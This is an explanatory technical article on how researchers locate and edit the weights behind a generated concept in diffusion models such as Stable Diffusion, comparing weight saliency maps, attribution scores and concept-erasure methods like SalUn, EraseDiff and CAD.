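# Locating the Weights Behind a Generated Concept in Diffusion Models: Saliency Maps, Attribution and Targeted Edits

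## What does it mean for weights to be responsible for a concept?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. The network stores what it has learned in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Stable Diffusion v1.4, released in 2022 and still the model behind most of the published work on this subject, has 860 million weights in its main part. It draws a dog when given the prompt "a dog", although no programmer wrote a rule for dogs and no weight is labelled. Researchers try to find which weights make the model draw a particular concept. A concept is anything a user can request in a prompt and a viewer or a classifier can recognise in the image, such as an object, a person, an art style or nudity.

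Much of the interest is practical, because developers want models that no longer produce certain things. Changing a model in this way is called concept erasure. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, treat retraining from scratch without the offending data as the gold standard, but retraining a diffusion model takes a lot of computation. Safeguards that leave the weights unchanged require less computation, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, object that users can bypass them once the source code is public. The remaining option is to edit the weights, and researchers hope that an edit does less damage if it changes only the weights that matter for the concept.

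Researchers readily call such weights "responsible" for a concept. The word covers several claims, and each needs its own evidence. Telling these claims apart requires some knowledge of how the model generates an image.

### From noise to a dog

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A separate network, the autoencoder, first learns to compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and to rebuild the image from it. The diffusion model removes noise only from the latent, which saves computation.

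A training step takes a captioned photograph, say of a dog on a beach, computes its latent, picks a step *t* at random and mixes in the amount of Gaussian noise ε that belongs to that step. The network, written ε_θ because θ stands for its weights, receives the noisy latent z_t, the step and the caption *c*, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, averaged over images, noise and steps:

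$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

This formula has no term for dogs. A network that uses the word "dog" in a caption predicts the noise in dog photographs a little better than one that ignores it, and training adjusts the weights to lower the error. This need not produce a separate set of weights for dogs.

To make a new picture, the program fills a latent with pure noise drawn from a random seed, so a different seed gives a different picture. The network predicts the noise, the sampler removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, often 50 times, before the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels. According to Li and colleagues, the early steps usually set a plausible layout and the middle and late steps fill in the detail. The network uses the same weights at every step, with only the number *t* to indicate the stage. When Li and colleagues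 restricted an erasing loss to the later steps, the predictions at the early steps still got worse, and they suspect this is because the steps share weights.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, 768 of them in v1.4. Rombach and colleagues trained their encoder together with the rest of the model. The released Stable Diffusion v1 models instead use a fixed, pretrained encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-3* page. The noise predictor was therefore trained with an encoder that already had its own way of representing "dog". Some of the weights responsible for the dog may be in the encoder, and a search confined to the noise predictor would miss them.

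The noise predictor in v1.4 is a U-Net, a network that processes the latent at successively coarser resolutions and then works back up to the full one. It consists mainly of convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, with attention layers in between. In a self-attention layer, every position in the latent draws on every other position, so that one end of the dog can match the other. In a cross-attention layer the positions draw on the prompt:

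$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \quad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\; K = W_K\,\tau(c),\; V = W_V\,\tau(c)$$

Here φ(z_t) stands for the U-Net's current features, τ(c) for the encoded prompt and *d* for the length of the query and key vectors. Each position in the picture has a query, and each token has a key and a value. The match between query and key determines how much of the token's value is added to that position. Where the match with "dog" is strong, the value computed from "dog" dominates. The words therefore affect the picture through the key and value matrices, W_K and W_V. This helps explain why, as Li and colleagues note, cross-attention is the part researchers most often fine-tune.

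*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor to v1.4 whose U-Net has 2.6 billion weights, about three times as many. Most of the increase comes from extra attention blocks and a second text encoder, which lengthens each token's list from 768 to 2,048 numbers. The paper also places the model in a line of development leading to pure transformer designs, which replace the U-Net with a stack of attention-based blocks. A finding about a particular U-Net layer in v1.4 does not necessarily have a counterpart in those designs.

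### Guidance and the condition direction

Samplers add one more device, and it gives researchers a handle on single concepts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to predict noise both with and without the condition, simply by blanking out the condition at random during training. For v1.4 the developers dropped the text 10% of the time, a figure that Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* gives. At each step of generation the network then makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. Their difference is the condition direction, the change that the prompt makes to the prediction (∅ stands for a blank prompt):

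$$\delta(c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)$$

The sampler uses the guided prediction ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s·δ(c). With s = 1 this is just the prediction with the prompt. Larger values exaggerate whatever the prompt contributes, and Ho and Salimans, who illustrate the effect with pictures of malamutes, find that they buy fidelity at the cost of variety. (They write the rule with a weight *w*, where s = 1 + w.)

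δ("dog") can be read as the model's working representation of a dog at that step because, if both predictions were exact, subtracting δ(c) from the noisy latent would move it in the direction that most raises the probability of the label "dog". Ho and Salimans derive this from Bayes' rule but caution that a real network's predictions are not exact, and their difference need not correspond to any classifier. The evidence that δ(c) carries the concept is therefore mostly empirical. In one demonstration, Li and colleagues ran 50 steps, numbered from 50 down to 1, and reversed the sign of δ(c) partway through. Reversing it at step 45 destroyed the image's structure, and reversing it at step 25 changed only fine details. When they reversed it at step 35, the image still looked natural but lost the attribute in the prompt: a doctor became a model, and old and young faces both became middle-aged.

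This makes δ(c) useful for building a concept loss, a loss that depends more on the concept than on the rest of the picture. The ordinary training loss on a photograph of a dog on a beach also depends on the beach and the light. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) instead measures a concept's presence by the squared gap between the prediction with the concept's name and the prediction with an empty prompt, which is the squared length of δ(c).

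### Weights, activations and layers

A weight stays fixed after training, whatever the prompt, while an activation is an intermediate result that the network computes afresh for each input. In a cross-attention layer, the entries of W_V are weights, and the value vector that W_V produces from the word "dog" consists of activations. The term "neuron" usually means a unit that computes one activation from a whole row of weights, and a layer contains many neurons.

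The papers use these terms more loosely, and some authors call single weights "neurons". Chavhan, Li and Hospedales subtitled their ConceptPrune paper with a phrase about "skilled neuron pruning", yet Nguyen and colleagues describe the method as removing parameters. The differences matter when results seem to conflict. Nguyen and colleagues point out that much earlier work located concepts by intervening on activations, and at the level of whole layers, where individual weights may have quite different roles. A layer and particular weights can both matter for generating dogs, but the layer's importance does not imply that most of its weights are involved.

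Two related lines of research use similar terms for different questions. Pixel saliency identifies which parts of an image mattered, such as the pixels in a photograph that count towards "dog". *Concept Saliency Maps to Visualize Relevant Features in Deep Generative Models* (Brocki and Chung, 2019) extended it from classifiers to generative models. Data attribution identifies which training images mattered. For example, *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the training images behind a model's "dog".

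### What "responsible" can mean

The weakest claim is that a concept loss is sensitive to a weight, meaning that a tiny change in the weight changes the loss noticeably. Gradients measure this sensitivity, and a weight saliency map records which gradients are large. Li and colleagues compute such maps from their erasing loss and then describe parameters as "responsible" for the target concept. The maps support only the narrower claim that a small change to these weights would change the loss.

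Weights are necessary for a concept if the model no longer produces the concept without them. Researchers test this by setting the chosen weights to 0, called zeroing, and looking at what the model then generates. Zero is a convention, and one could rescale the weights instead, but Nguyen and colleagues remark that there is no obvious amount to rescale them by, while zeroing removes them completely.

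In this field, a set of weights is sufficient for a concept if changing those weights alone, with all the others frozen, is enough to change the concept. This is the property that matters for editing, and Fan and colleagues built SalUn on it, directing updates to the salient weights rather than the rest of the model. Sufficiency in this sense doesn't mean that the selected weights could generate a dog by themselves, since the model can't produce an image without the rest of the U-Net.

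None of these claims entails the others. A weight already close to zero may have a steep gradient, yet removing it changes almost nothing, so the output can be sensitive to a weight that isn't necessary. If two groups of weights can each turn the word "dog" into a dog, the model still generates dogs after either group is set to zero. Neither group is necessary, even though the model relies entirely on the two of them to produce dogs. Sufficiency can also hold for weights that had little to do with dogs before the edit, because training might teach them to divert the prompt to something else while leaving the weights that originally produced dogs unchanged.

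The located weights should also be specific, meaning that they matter for the target concept and not for others. Necessity alone is not enough, because zeroing the whole U-Net removes the dogs, so by that test the whole U-Net is responsible for dogs, and equally for churches and parachutes. Nguyen and colleagues combine both requirements in the hypothesis that removing a small number of components stops the model from generating a concept and leaves other concepts unaffected.

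One of the concepts they tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4 was the English springer, a dog breed. They scored each weight by its estimated contribution, zeroed 0.1% of the weights, generated 500 images for each of ten object classes and labelled them with ResNet50, a standard image classifier. The classifier recognised 93.8% of the springer images as springers before the edit and 1.4% afterwards. Average accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 76.4% to 71.9%. This is strong evidence of necessity, at least for plain prompts and for this breed, since a picture of another kind of dog would also count as a successful removal. Specificity is only approximate and varies with the concept. When they removed "garbage truck" in the same way, accuracy on the other classes dropped by almost 14 points. Removing Rembrandt's style could also disturb Caravaggio's, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that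 some weights serve several concepts at once.

In the same comparison, ConceptPrune brought the springer down slightly further, to 1.0%, but left the other classes at 62.0%. Since the side effects differ, the two methods must have removed different weights. Yet both selections pass the test of necessity for the springer, so passing it cannot show that a method has found *the* dog weights.

### The usual measures

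The percentages above measure classifier accuracy on generated images, which is the share of images generated for a class that a ready-made classifier assigns to that class. This metric suits objects because good classifiers exist for them.

Researchers mostly measure nudity with the I2P count, which is the number of exposed body parts that a detector called NudeNet finds in images made from the Inappropriate Image Prompts set. Nguyen and colleagues used 4,702 of these prompts. The unedited v1.4 scored 798, and zeroing 0.075% of the weights cut the count to 43.

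FID (Fréchet inception distance) tracks general image quality by comparing the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score rates how well each image matches its prompt, and higher is better. On 30,000 everyday prompts, the nudity edit barely changed the CLIP score, from 31.32 to 31.30, and lowered FID from 14.1 to 12.4, nominally an improvement on the original model. Small changes in either metric deserve some caution, because Podell and colleagues found that neither reflected the gains users saw in SDXL.

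## How is a weight saliency map computed?

The best-known method for computing a weight saliency map comes from SalUn (saliency unlearning), which Fan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2024. It needs only gradients, which ordinary training already computes. The idea comes from pixel saliency, which often uses the gradient of a classifier's output with respect to each pixel. SalUn takes the gradient with respect to each weight instead. It also draws on pruning, in which developers delete weights that a network doesn't need. Fan and colleagues point out that the weights left after pruning already form a kind of saliency map, one meant to preserve general performance. Researchers had tried using these sparse patterns for unlearning, but a good pattern is hard to find for a diffusion model, and the sparse model may perform worse. SalUn keeps every weight and uses its map only to decide which ones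 further training may change.

### From forget set to map

The procedure starts with a forget set, a collection of images of the concept, each paired with a prompt. For an object class such as the English springer, the set contains images of springers, each paired with the prompt "an image of English springer". For nudity, Fan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate 800 images from the single prompt "a photo of a nude person". A different prompt or different random noise may produce a different map.

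The program computes the usual noise-prediction error on these images, and backpropagation gives one number for every weight, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The program averages these slopes over images, noise draws and steps while it holds the weights at their original values θ_o. Finally it drops the signs and marks every weight whose average slope reaches a threshold γ:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta_o)\right| \ge \gamma\right)$$

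L_f is the diffusion loss on the forget set, and 𝟙 is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. For a network with just four weights, whose average slopes are 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.02, the map would be 1, 1, 0, 0 with γ = 0.3.

The method averages the slopes before dropping their signs, so positive and negative slopes cancel. If raising a weight helps with half of the springer photographs and hurts equally with the other half, its average slope is zero and the map leaves it out, even if the weight strongly affects each picture.

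L_f is the ordinary training loss, not a loss specific to the concept, so the lawn behind the springer also affects the map. Fan and colleagues took this loss from gradient ascent, an older unlearning method that trains the model to do worse on the forget set, and they note that the forgetting losses of other methods would also work.

### Training only the marked weights

The map divides the model into a part that may change and a part that stays exactly as it was. If Δθ is the change that training makes, the edited model is

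$$\theta_u = m \odot (\theta_o + \Delta\theta) + (1-m) \odot \theta_o$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In practice the program computes the map once, before the edit begins, and multiplies the gradient by it at every later training step, so that unmarked weights receive an update of zero.

The loss for this second phase differs from the loss behind the map. It adapts random labelling, a method for classifiers that retrains the network on forget-set images with wrong labels. For a diffusion model, SalUn pairs the unwanted prompt *c* with a different prompt *c′* and pulls the two noise predictions together:

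$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t,t,c') - \epsilon_{\theta_u}(z_t,t,c) \rVert_2^2\right] + \beta\, L_r(\theta_u)$$

The first term equals the squared distance between the condition directions δ(c′) and δ(c), because the predictions with a blank prompt cancel. In the nudity experiment, c′ was "a photo of a person wearing clothes", so training taught the model to generate a dressed person when prompted for a nude one. The second term, L_r, is the ordinary diffusion loss on the retain set, here 800 generated images of dressed people. It penalises damage to everything the retain set covers, and β sets its influence (0.5 for Stable Diffusion). SalUn protects other concepts both by freezing half of the weights and by including the retain term, so it is hard to tell from the final result how much the map contributed.

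### What the threshold decides

Fan and colleagues set γ to the median. They describe it as the median of the gradient itself, but the 50% sparsity they report requires the median of the absolute values. A map made this way always marks half of the weights, about 430 million in Stable Diffusion v1.4, whether the concept is an English springer, a church or nudity. The size of the map therefore doesn't indicate how localised the concept is. Nguyen and colleagues, by comparison, suppressed the springer by zeroing 0.1% of the weights.

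Large maps also overlap by chance. Two maps that each mark a random half of the network's weights will share, on average, half of their marked weights. An overlap between the "dog" map and the "church" map is informative only if it differs from the overlap expected by chance.

SalUn tests other thresholds in its appendix on a DDPM, an early type of diffusion model that works on pixels. The model generates 32-by-32-pixel images in the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the class to forget was "airplane". When only the top 10% of the weights could change, the model still generated airplanes. When 90% could change, the airplanes disappeared but image quality fell. The failure at 10% could mean that "airplane" occupies more than a tenth of the weights. It could equally mean that the edit was too weak, since changing fewer weights alters the model less in the same number of training steps,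 and a longer run might have succeeded.

The best setting also varies with the task. In the tests on image classifiers, the best map became smaller as the amount of data to forget grew, and Fan and colleagues say that 50% is not a universal choice. *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that image quality collapsed when SalUn could change half the weights of one-step models, which generate an image in a single pass through the network. The remedy was to let SalUn change only the top 5%. The threshold mainly limits how far an edit can disturb the model, so this lower setting is not evidence that concepts in one-step models are ten times as compact.

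### Why a large gradient can mislead

If training changes a weight by a small amount Δ, the loss changes by roughly the slope times Δ. Slopes are therefore useful for fine-tuning, because changing the weights with the steepest slopes lowers the loss fastest. Removing a weight, however, changes the loss by roughly the slope times the weight's current value. In the four-weight example, suppose the weight with slope 0.8 has the value 0.001 and the weight with slope 0.1 has the value 2. Setting the first to zero changes the loss by about 0.0008, and setting the second to zero changes it by about 0.2, although only the first is on the map. These estimates are rough because they assume the slope stays constant as the weight goes to zero.

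A further difficulty arises because the model has already finished training. Training pushes the average gradient over all images towards zero. If dogs make up a share *p* of the training images, then at an exact optimum

$$p\,\nabla L_{\text{dog}} + (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{rest}} = 0$$

for every weight. Now take a weight that affects only pictures of dogs. Its gradient on the rest is zero, so its gradient on dogs must be zero too, and the map leaves it out. The weights with large dog gradients are those on which dogs and other subjects pull in opposite directions. A perfectly specialised dog weight would be invisible to this method. Real training stops short of an exact optimum, and the images in a forget set need not come from the training data, so the effect is a tendency and not a strict rule. But it runs against the intuition that the map picks out specialists.

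Small gradients are also hard to measure. The gradient for a single image depends heavily on the randomly drawn noise and step *t*. When a weight's true average gradient is close to zero, its average over a limited sample is mostly sampling error, so ranking such weights by absolute value tends to put those with the most variable gradients at the top.

A recent test on classifiers is consistent with this. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) computed SalUn's map for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. They also built a map from the average *squared* gradient, which ignores direction and so includes the fluctuations. Of all the weights marked by either map, 83% to 94% were marked by both, compared with about 33% for two random halves of the weights. Maps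 for different classes also overlapped heavily. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the squared gradient was in the last layers before any threshold was applied, so the map may largely reflect where this network has large gradients for any class. The 92% figure can't be assumed to hold for a U-Net, which has a different shape and a different loss, but the same check would be easy to run there.

### How well SalUn works, and what the map adds

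SalUn as a whole performed well for 2023. Fan and colleagues made Stable Diffusion forget each of Imagenette's ten object classes in turn. They measured FID on the remaining classes and unlearning accuracy, which is the share of images generated for the forgotten class that a classifier does not assign to it. They compared SalUn with two earlier erasure methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Forget-Me-Not.

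| Method | Unlearning accuracy, average (%) | FID, average |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 99.82 | 1.22 |
| ESD | 99.40 | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.54 | 1.30 |

SalUn's lead over ESD is narrow and uneven. ESD had the better FID for four of the ten classes, including tench, a fish (1.22 against SalUn's 2.53). For nudity on Stable Diffusion v1.4, SalUn left fewer exposed body parts than either of the other two methods. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the saliency map, because the three methods also train on different losses.

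A fairer test keeps the loss and changes only the mask. Fan and colleagues ran such a test on the CIFAR-10 DDPM, replacing the saliency map with a random mask. With the random mask, the model produced pure noise for some "airplane" requests and poorer images for several other classes, while SalUn's images stayed clean. They present this result as a small grid of sample images, which is weak evidence for their claim that the mask is "key" to unlearning in image generation.

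They also apply random labelling without a mask to the same DDPM, and its images of the other classes become much worse. The comparison may not be fair, because the paper describes plain random labelling as fine-tuning on the forget set alone, whereas SalUn adds the retain term. If the unmasked run lacked that term, its absence could explain the damage just as well as the missing mask.

The paper gives numbers for classifiers, which had to forget a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. It scored each method by its average gap, over four accuracy measures, from a model retrained without those images. Adding the mask to random labelling cut this gap from 7.15 to 1.15 points. The run times suggest that the unmasked baseline did train on retained data in this case. It took 2.64 minutes, almost the same as the 2.66 minutes with the mask, while fine-tuning on the retained 90% alone took 2.37.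 So the comparison looks reasonably fair, although the weighting of the retain term may still have differed.

Nearly all of the improvement, however, comes from one of the four measures, a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an image was in the training data. On the accuracy of forgetting, the masked and unmasked versions were almost equally far from the retrained model (2.39 and 2.37 points). The mask helped less with other unlearning methods, and for gradient ascent the gap only fell from 4.12 to 4.06. The experiment also tested forgetting a random tenth of the training images rather than a concept, so it provides little evidence about whether a map can find the weights behind a concept.

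Habbati and colleagues ran the stricter version on whole classes, comparing SalUn's mask, a random mask of equal size and no mask under the same loss, retain term and amount of training. The forgotten class was equally recoverable from the network's internal activations in all three cases. This is direct evidence against the map, but only for small classifiers and one outcome. A good mask may still protect image quality in a diffusion model, as the DDPM pictures seem to show.

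### EraseDiff: choosing directions instead of weights

Wu, Le and colleagues claim in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2025) that their method, EraseDiff, does better without a saliency map than methods that use one. If so, the map is not essential. They argue that the real obstacle is a conflict between two gradients: the step that best erases the concept often harms the retained images, and simply adding the two losses makes training swing back and forth between them.

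At each iteration, EraseDiff first trains a temporary copy of the model on the forgetting loss alone for a few steps, to see how low that loss can go. Call the remaining distance *G*. The actual update is then

$$u = \nabla L_r + \lambda \nabla G, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{a - \nabla G^{\top}\nabla L_r}{\lVert \nabla G \rVert^2}\right)$$

where *a* is the minimum progress on forgetting that the step must make. If the step that preserves the retained images already makes enough progress, λ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm adds just enough of the forgetting gradient to reach *a*. No saliency map enters the calculation.

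EraseDiff does not always train the whole network. According to the supplement to the preprint *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024), the researchers fine-tuned only the layers outside cross-attention for nudity. This restriction is also a mask, but they chose it by layer type rather than by gradient. The supplement lists no such restriction for the object classes.

On Imagenette, with Stable Diffusion v1.4, EraseDiff averaged 99.91% unlearning accuracy and an FID of 1.11. The comparison figures for SalUn, 99.82% and 1.22, come from the SalUn paper. The accuracy gap is about one image in a thousand. When Wu and colleagues tuned SalUn to forget more, its accuracy rose to 99.88% and its FID to 1.29.

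The evidence that EraseDiff is faster comes from the CIFAR-10 DDPM, where it took 12.70 minutes and SalUn took 28.17, not counting the time SalUn needs to compute its map. But SalUn forgot more thoroughly. A classifier gave its "airplane" images a 0.07 probability of being airplanes, against 0.22 to 0.24 for two versions of EraseDiff, which had the better FID. On v1.4, SalUn also removed more nudity, while EraseDiff did less harm to images for everyday prompts, with an FID of 17.01 against 25.06. Wu and colleagues say they don't expect to beat SalUn on every test, but their results show that an eraser can compete with it without computing a saliency map.

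### Soft masks and masks that move

A hard threshold lets a weight just above the median change freely and freezes one just below it, even though their gradients may be almost identical. Fan and colleagues tried a softer alternative that computes no map in advance. It lets every weight change but adds a penalty proportional to |θ − θ_o|, the distance from the original value. After each training step, the algorithm shrinks every weight's total change by a fixed amount and cancels any change smaller than that. The weights that still differ from their original values at the end serve as the map. This method did worse than the hard threshold on the 10% forgetting task, with an average gap of 2.19 points against 1.15.

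Tran and Le (2025), in *WSS-CL*, keep the gradient *g* from the forgetting loss but turn it into a graded mask, using the S-shaped sigmoid function σ:

$$s = \left|\,2\left(\sigma(g) - 0.5\right)\right|$$

The program multiplies each weight's update by *s*, which lies between 0 and 1. When the weight's gradient *g* is small, *s* is very nearly |g|/2. Gradients in a trained network are mostly small, so this mask mainly scales each update down by a multiplier proportional to the size of the weight's gradient. It needs no threshold.

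WSS-CL combines the mask with a new training loss, but Tran and Le also ran that loss with a hard mask and with no mask, which makes their results more informative than most. They used ResNet-18 classifiers, and the numbers are average gaps to a retrained model, so lower is better.

| Dataset and share of images to forget | No mask | Hard mask | Soft mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
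| CIFAR-10, 50% | 1.85 | 1.93 | 1.54 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 2.66 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 4.64 | 5.17 | 3.44 |

The soft mask performed best in all four settings, by a trivial margin in the top row and a substantial one in the bottom row. The hard mask performed worse than no mask in three of the four. Tran and Le conclude that WSS-CL can also stop Stable Diffusion from producing offensive images, but they tested no image generator.

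Another weakness of SalUn is that it computes its map from the original weights, which the edit then changes. *PECKER* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recomputes a hard mask during training. The mask applies only to updates that serve forgetting. Updates that serve the retained classes may change every weight, so no part of the model stays frozen. PECKER builds on Score Forgetting Distillation, an existing method for one-step diffusion generators that has no mask and is therefore a natural baseline. On CIFAR-10, PECKER raised unlearning accuracy from 93.72% to 98.76%, and FID hardly changed (5.71 to 5.81). On STL-10, another set of ten object classes, accuracy rose only from 99.15% to 99.54%, while FID improved from 20.84 to 19.49. These results are the best numerical sign so far that a gradient mask can help a diffusion model forget, but they cover only the airplane class and include no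 comparison with a random mask.

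## How much does each weight contribute?

A developer who plans to delete weights needs to know how each deletion would affect the concept, and the size of a gradient does not show that. Nguyen and colleagues' method, CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Model, NeurIPS 2025), gives every weight an attribution score, which estimates how much a measure of the concept would fall if the weight were set to zero. The score can be positive or negative, regardless of the weight's sign.

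### Learning from random knock-outs

The idea comes from work on classifiers. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, divide a network into components, for instance the filters of its convolutions, and try to predict how its output for one picture changes when some of them are missing. Their program zeroes a random 5% or 10% of the components, records the output, and repeats this many thousands of times with different random sets. It then fits a linear model to the records:

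$$\text{output} \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i m_i$$

Here *m_i* is 1 if component *i* stayed and 0 if the program zeroed it, and the fitted α_i is the component's contribution.

Components of a deep network interact, so their effects need not add up. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the fitted regressions on new random knock-outs. For the classifier ResNet-50, predicted and actual outputs had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 when the predictions came from zeroing each component alone and adding up the effects. The regression probably does better because it measures each component's effect while others are also missing, as they are in the test.

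They also caution that α_i partly measures how later layers respond to unfamiliar values. These layers still receive output from a zeroed component, but zeroing shifts that output to values unlike those they received in training.

The method takes too many runs to be practical for single weights. Shah and colleagues ran 50,000 knock-outs for the 2,306 filters of a small classifier, 100,000 for 22,720 filters in ResNet-50, and 200,000 for 82,944 rows of weights in a vision transformer. They could use two to five times fewer with a modest loss of accuracy. But even at the transformer's 2.4 runs per component, the lowest of the three ratios, the 860 million weights of Stable Diffusion v1.4 would need about two billion runs, or some 65 years at one run per second. A diffusion model also needs many passes to make a single image.

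### Weight times gradient

Nguyen and colleagues keep the linear model and skip the knock-outs. Let *J* be any number that says how strongly the model expresses the concept. A first-order Taylor expansion predicts *J* after a change in the weights from its value and slopes before the change:

$$J(\tilde{w}) \approx J(w) + \sum_i (\tilde{w}_i - w_i)\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Zeroing a set of weights *S* means that w̃_i = 0 for every weight in *S*, while the others stay as they were. The fall in *J* is then

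$$J(w) - J(\tilde{w}) \approx \sum_{i \in S} w_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

Each weight's attribution score is the one term it contributes to this sum. Backpropagation computes all the gradients together, so the program scores every weight at once. In the authors' timings, CAD erased an object in 66 seconds on one graphics card, while ESD took about 95 minutes.

An example with three weights shows what the multiplication changes. Let J = 10a + 2b + c², where the weights are a = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 1.5 (*c* is not a prompt here).

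| Weight | Value | Gradient | Weight × gradient | Actual fall in *J* when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| *c* | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |

The most important weight differs by method. It is *a* according to the gradient, which SalUn's map relies on, *c* according to the attribution score, and *b* according to actual removal. The score is exact for *a* and *b* because *J* is linear in each. For *c*, it gives twice the true effect because it assumes the slope of c² stays at 3, when the slope falls to zero as *c* does.

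Two known methods would correct the score in this example. The first adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature. This subtracts ½ · 1.5² · 2 = 2.25 from the score of *c* and leaves the correct value, 2.25. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes such a second-order correction for attribution patching, which applies the same first-order approximation to activations. The second method, integrated gradients, uses the average slope between *c* = 1.5 and *c* = 0. The slope of *c*² averages 1.5 over that range, so the score is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. CAD uses the first-order score without either correction.

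Neither the score nor the linear model accounts for weights that work in combination. Weights in successive layers multiply one another, as in *J* = *d*·*e* with *d* = 2 and *e* = 3. Each weight scores 6, and zeroing either one lowers *J* by 6. The scores add up to 12, but zeroing both weights lowers *J* by only 6. The same example shows why the score is still better founded than the gradient. If *d* becomes 20 and *e* becomes 0.3, the model computes the same result as before. Both scores remain 6, but the gradients change from 3 and 2 to 0.3 and 20, which reverses their order.

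### What the score measures

The score depends on the choice of *J*. For erasure, Nguyen and colleagues set *J* to the squared length of δ(c), the gap between the predictions with and without the prompt, averaged over noisy versions of images the model generated for the concept. They avoid the ordinary training loss because it gave poorer results in earlier erasure work. A possible reason is that training drives the gradient of its own loss towards zero, so a perfectly specialised dog weight would score low, just as it does in a saliency map. Training never minimised the gap between the two predictions, so the gradient of the gap does not tend to vanish.

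The program treats the prediction with the empty prompt as a constant when it computes gradients, although the same weights produce both that prediction and the one with the prompt. The score therefore reflects only a weight's effect on the prediction with the prompt. A weight that shifts both predictions by the same amount can score highly, even though zeroing it would not change the gap between them. Some high-scoring weights may thus contribute to image generation in general rather than to the concept specifically.

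*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) computes the gradient of the CLIP score between the concept's prompt and the finished image, and marks cross-attention weights whose gradient is unusually large. The CLIP score is closer to what a viewer sees than a difference between noise predictions is. But computing its gradient requires backpropagating through the generation process, and Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) warn in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* that doing this over many denoising steps can make gradients unstable. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) multiplies each weight by its gradient, as CAD does, but takes the absolute value, so the score cannot separate weights that support a concept from weights that work against it. It then trains the top 5% of weights instead of zeroing them.

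### Zeroing the highest scores

CAD-Erase, the editing algorithm built on these scores, zeroes the weights with the highest positive scores in each row of the linear layers it edits, rather than across the whole network. For objects, it zeroes at most 0.1% of each row. This per-row limit spreads the zeroed weights evenly within a layer, so the even spread is not evidence of where the model stores the concept.

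The English springer nearly disappeared, which was typical of the ten Imagenette classes tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4. Those results come from the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the latent separately. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in other parts of the U-Net. The figures are averages over the ten erased classes.

| Where the program zeroes weights | Accuracy on the erased class (%) | Accuracy on the other nine (%) |
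|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8 | 71.2 |
| Self-attention | 5.3 | 58.0 |
| Cross-attention | 25.4 | 42.3 |
| Residual connections | 19.0 | 20.9 |

In the residual connections, the other classes degrade almost as much as the target, so the scores there pick out weights that the model needs for everything. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that concepts are much more entangled outside the feed-forward layers. The first-order estimate could also be less accurate there, for instance because the softmax in attention is strongly curved. Either way, the evidence for a small, separable set of object weights in v1.4 comes only from the feed-forward layers. Two other methods, ConceptPrune and the later Forget-It-All, score only the weights in the second linear layer of the feed-forward network, according to the overview in *Robust Concept Erasure in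 Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026). *Forget-It-All* (2026) combines the scores over the denoising steps and ranks the weights twice, within each output channel and across the whole layer.

UCE erases these objects better than zeroing weights does. It rewrites cross-attention so that the concept's name maps to something else, and it averaged 3.3% on the erased classes and 78.9% on the others. It did no measurable harm overall, even though it edited the layers where CAD did a great deal of harm.

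For nudity, CAD scored weights with the prompt "naked". After the edit, 43 nudity detections remained on I2P, compared with 62 for ConceptPrune, 88 for ESD and 229 for UCE. Detections of exposed female breasts fell from 271 to 6, but those of male genitalia fell only from 18 to 13, so the located weights do not account for everything that "naked" refers to.

The paper does not explain why FID improved after this edit. The four competing erasure methods all raised FID slightly, and the improvement did not appear on Stable Diffusion v2.1, where FID went from 12.86 to 12.87. It is safer to conclude from the v1.4 result only that the edit did no obvious damage.

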